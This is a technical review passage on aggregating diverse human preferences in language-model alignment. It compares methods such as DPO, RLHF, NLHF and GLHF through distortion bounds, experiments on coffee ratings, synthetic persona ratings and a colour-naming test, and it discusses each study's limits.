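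In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) use pairs of labels from the same annotator to approximately correct DPO's objective. If every type of user labels each pair of answers, they can find the best policy exactly, but their method discards the answer pairs on which the types disagree. They prove that no method that trains the policy directly can use those pairs and still be guaranteed to find the best policy. Using all the data would require separate reward models for different users, which take a lot of compute to train and space to store.

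Another option is to ask raters to choose the best of three alternatives. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) takes this approach after showing that, if utilities follow a joint normal distribution, pairwise choices are not enough to identify how the utilities of different alternatives are correlated. Best-of-three choices also help in the minority–majority population with β = 5 and ε = 0.01, where the special alternative *a* is the best. Under the Plackett–Luce model, raters who choose between *a* and two ordinary alternatives pick *a* 33.9 per cent of the time. In the mirror-image population, where *a* is the worst, they pick it 33.6 per cent of the time. This difference is tiny, but the two populations have identical pairwise win rates.

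### Utilities that depend on a few features

A rule might also do better if it used information about the structure of people's utilities. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, describe each alternative by d features, such as how detailed or how friendly an answer is. A voter's utility for an alternative is a weighted sum of its features. All features and weights are nonnegative. Each alternative's features sum to 1, as do each voter's weights.

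The distortion then depends on the number of features instead of the number of alternatives:

| | Best known guarantee | No rule can do better than |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised, features known | order √d | order √d |
| Randomised, features unknown | order d | order √d |
| Deterministic, features known | order d³ | order d² |

The deterministic rule behind the d³ bound keeps the alternative that has the most of each feature, then holds a plurality vote among these at most d finalists. Every voter puts a weight of at least 1/d on some feature, and the finalist for that feature has at least 1/d of it, so each voter's favourite finalist is worth at least 1/d² to them. The winner is the favourite of at least 1/d of the voters, so its average utility is at least 1/d³.

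These results rest on very different assumptions from those behind D*(β). Voters rank the alternatives without error, so there is no noise from which to infer strength of preference. Ge and colleagues also assume that the alternatives are varied enough to match every voter's weights, which guarantees each voter an alternative worth at least 1/d. This excludes the nearly indifferent majority in the worst case for D*(β). Language models' internal representations often have thousands of dimensions. When d is 4,096, √d is 64, so linear structure alone gives a much weaker guarantee than noise does at β = 5.

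Results on real data were more encouraging. Ge and colleagues used film ratings from MovieLens and a survey of opinions on abortion to calculate the worst distortion over all linear utilities consistent with the votes. This distortion fell as they used more features, although the theoretical limits rise with the number of features.

### Losses measured on coffee ratings

To measure distortion, a researcher needs the utilities that are hidden from the rule. Brodkey and colleagues used the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which 3,744 people rated all four coffees from 1 to 5. They treated the ratings as utilities, converting a rating of 1 to a utility of 0 and a rating of 5 to a utility of 1. They set aside 375 people to help choose the groups, which left 3,369. The groups were everyone, people aged 45 or over, women, people with less coffee expertise, people with children, and people who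 worked from home.

Each person in the training data supplied one simulated comparison. In the main test, β was infinite, so the higher-rated coffee always won, and a coin flip settled ties. Brodkey and colleagues trained on nine tenths of the people, measured average utility on the rest, and repeated this with many splits. The KL budget was 0.5 relative to a uniform lottery, so a policy could serve any one coffee at most about 73 per cent of the time.

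Brodkey and colleagues also built an artificial dataset with Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic. The model rated six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?", two of which were wrong, while playing 16 personas who differed in age, education, technical background and taste in writing. They combined separate ratings into 1,664 artificial respondents and used 1,497 of them for the test.

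The following table gives the distortion in the worst-served group, averaged over the splits:

| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with six groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Uniform lottery, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee study, GLHF reduced the worst-group distortion by 0.20 compared with NLHF, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.15 to 0.25. But for the whole population, the distortion was 0.992 with GLHF and 1.005 with NLHF. NLHF was nearly optimal on average but served some groups worse than a random choice of coffee would have. When Brodkey and colleagues increased the KL budget for NLHF, it did better for the whole population but worse for older people, women and less expert drinkers.

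This is good evidence that group information helps when groups disagree, but it probably overstates the typical benefit. After exploring the coffee data, Brodkey and colleagues chose some of the groups because their preferences differed from the majority's. The comparison also included no other method that uses group membership. The artificial respondents were one model playing 16 roles, and their disagreements may not resemble those between people.

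### Measured losses and the worst case

Brodkey and colleagues repeated the tests with Bradley–Terry noise. With passive sampling, the worst-group distortion of GLHF was as follows:

| β | Limit with unlimited data, D*(β) | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.125 | 1.530 |
| 4 | 2.07 | 1.105 | 1.103 |
| no noise | none | 1.091 | 1.099 |

The measured loss fell as raters became more reliable, although D*(β) rises, because the samples were small. The coffee dataset had about 3,000 comparisons across six pairs, or about 500 per pair, which gives each win rate a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. At β = 0.5, a difference of one rating point changes a rater's choice probability by only 3.1 percentage points. The artificial dataset had about 90 comparisons per pair, so its standard error was 5.3 percentage points. This sampling error explains how the losses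 at β = 0.5 could exceed a limit that assumes unlimited data.

The finite-sample theorem guarantees nothing for samples this small, though the algorithm did far better than the theorem's bound. For the smallest coffee group, the formula for ε gives more than 2, but a margin can never exceed 1.

At β = 4, both measured losses were about half the limit. NLHF had a worst-group distortion of 1.27 for coffee and 1.32 for the answers, also well below 2.07, even though its guarantee covers only the population as a whole. The coffee data left little room for large losses, since even a uniform lottery came within 12 per cent of the best in the worst-served group. People rating four drinkable coffees are also unlikely to resemble the minority–majority population behind the worst case.

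Noise may have helped in one case. With active sampling, GLHF's distortion on the answers about the sky was 1.059 at β = 4 and 1.069 without noise. A difference of 0.01 is weak evidence, and a proper test would need far more comparisons to keep sampling error from hiding an effect this small.

### Evidence on Borda and RLHF

Neither study by Brodkey and colleagues included Borda or RLHF, so neither tests whether Borda loses up to twice as much as maximal lotteries. They do report a theoretical limit on RLHF's distortion from Oko and colleagues (2026). If developers draw both answers in each comparison from the reference policy and cap the fitted rewards, RLHF's distortion is at most a constant times β when β is at least 1. It therefore grows at the same rate as NLHF's distortion, although the constant may be larger.

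Shirali and colleagues give a real example in which Borda and average utility disagree. In a Pew Research Center survey, 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, choosing from four options that ranged from "very likely" to "not at all likely". Shirali and colleagues estimated utilities for Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned toward neither party. Borda ranked the third option first, although it was the second or third choice of each group, while "not at all likely" had the highest average utility. A modest change in how often each option appeared as an opponent also changed the Borda winner. The utilities are estimates from a model of choice, and Shirali and colleagues selected the question, so the example shows that the problem can occur but not how often it does.

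Maura-Rivero and colleagues compared RLHF with a form of NLHF by training Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, to name a favourite colour. They simulated 2,048 noiseless comparisons from populations with known rankings and set the KL penalty to zero.

| Population | RLHF | NLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Two of five rank red, green, blue; three rank blue, red, green | almost always red | almost always blue |
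| The same five people without green | almost always blue | almost always blue |
| Three equal groups whose majorities form a cycle | always green | each colour about a third of the time |

The trained models behaved as the theory predicts for Borda and maximal lotteries. The RLHF model switched from blue to red when green became available, even though preferences between red and blue had not changed. The test was easier for NLHF than real training would be, because the algorithm took the win rates directly from the data instead of estimating them with another model.

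The simulated people have rankings but no utilities, so the experiment tests whether each method respects majorities, not whether it achieves high average utility. In the first population, RLHF chooses red, which is the better choice when it has the higher average utility, as it did when each person valued their second choice at 0.5.
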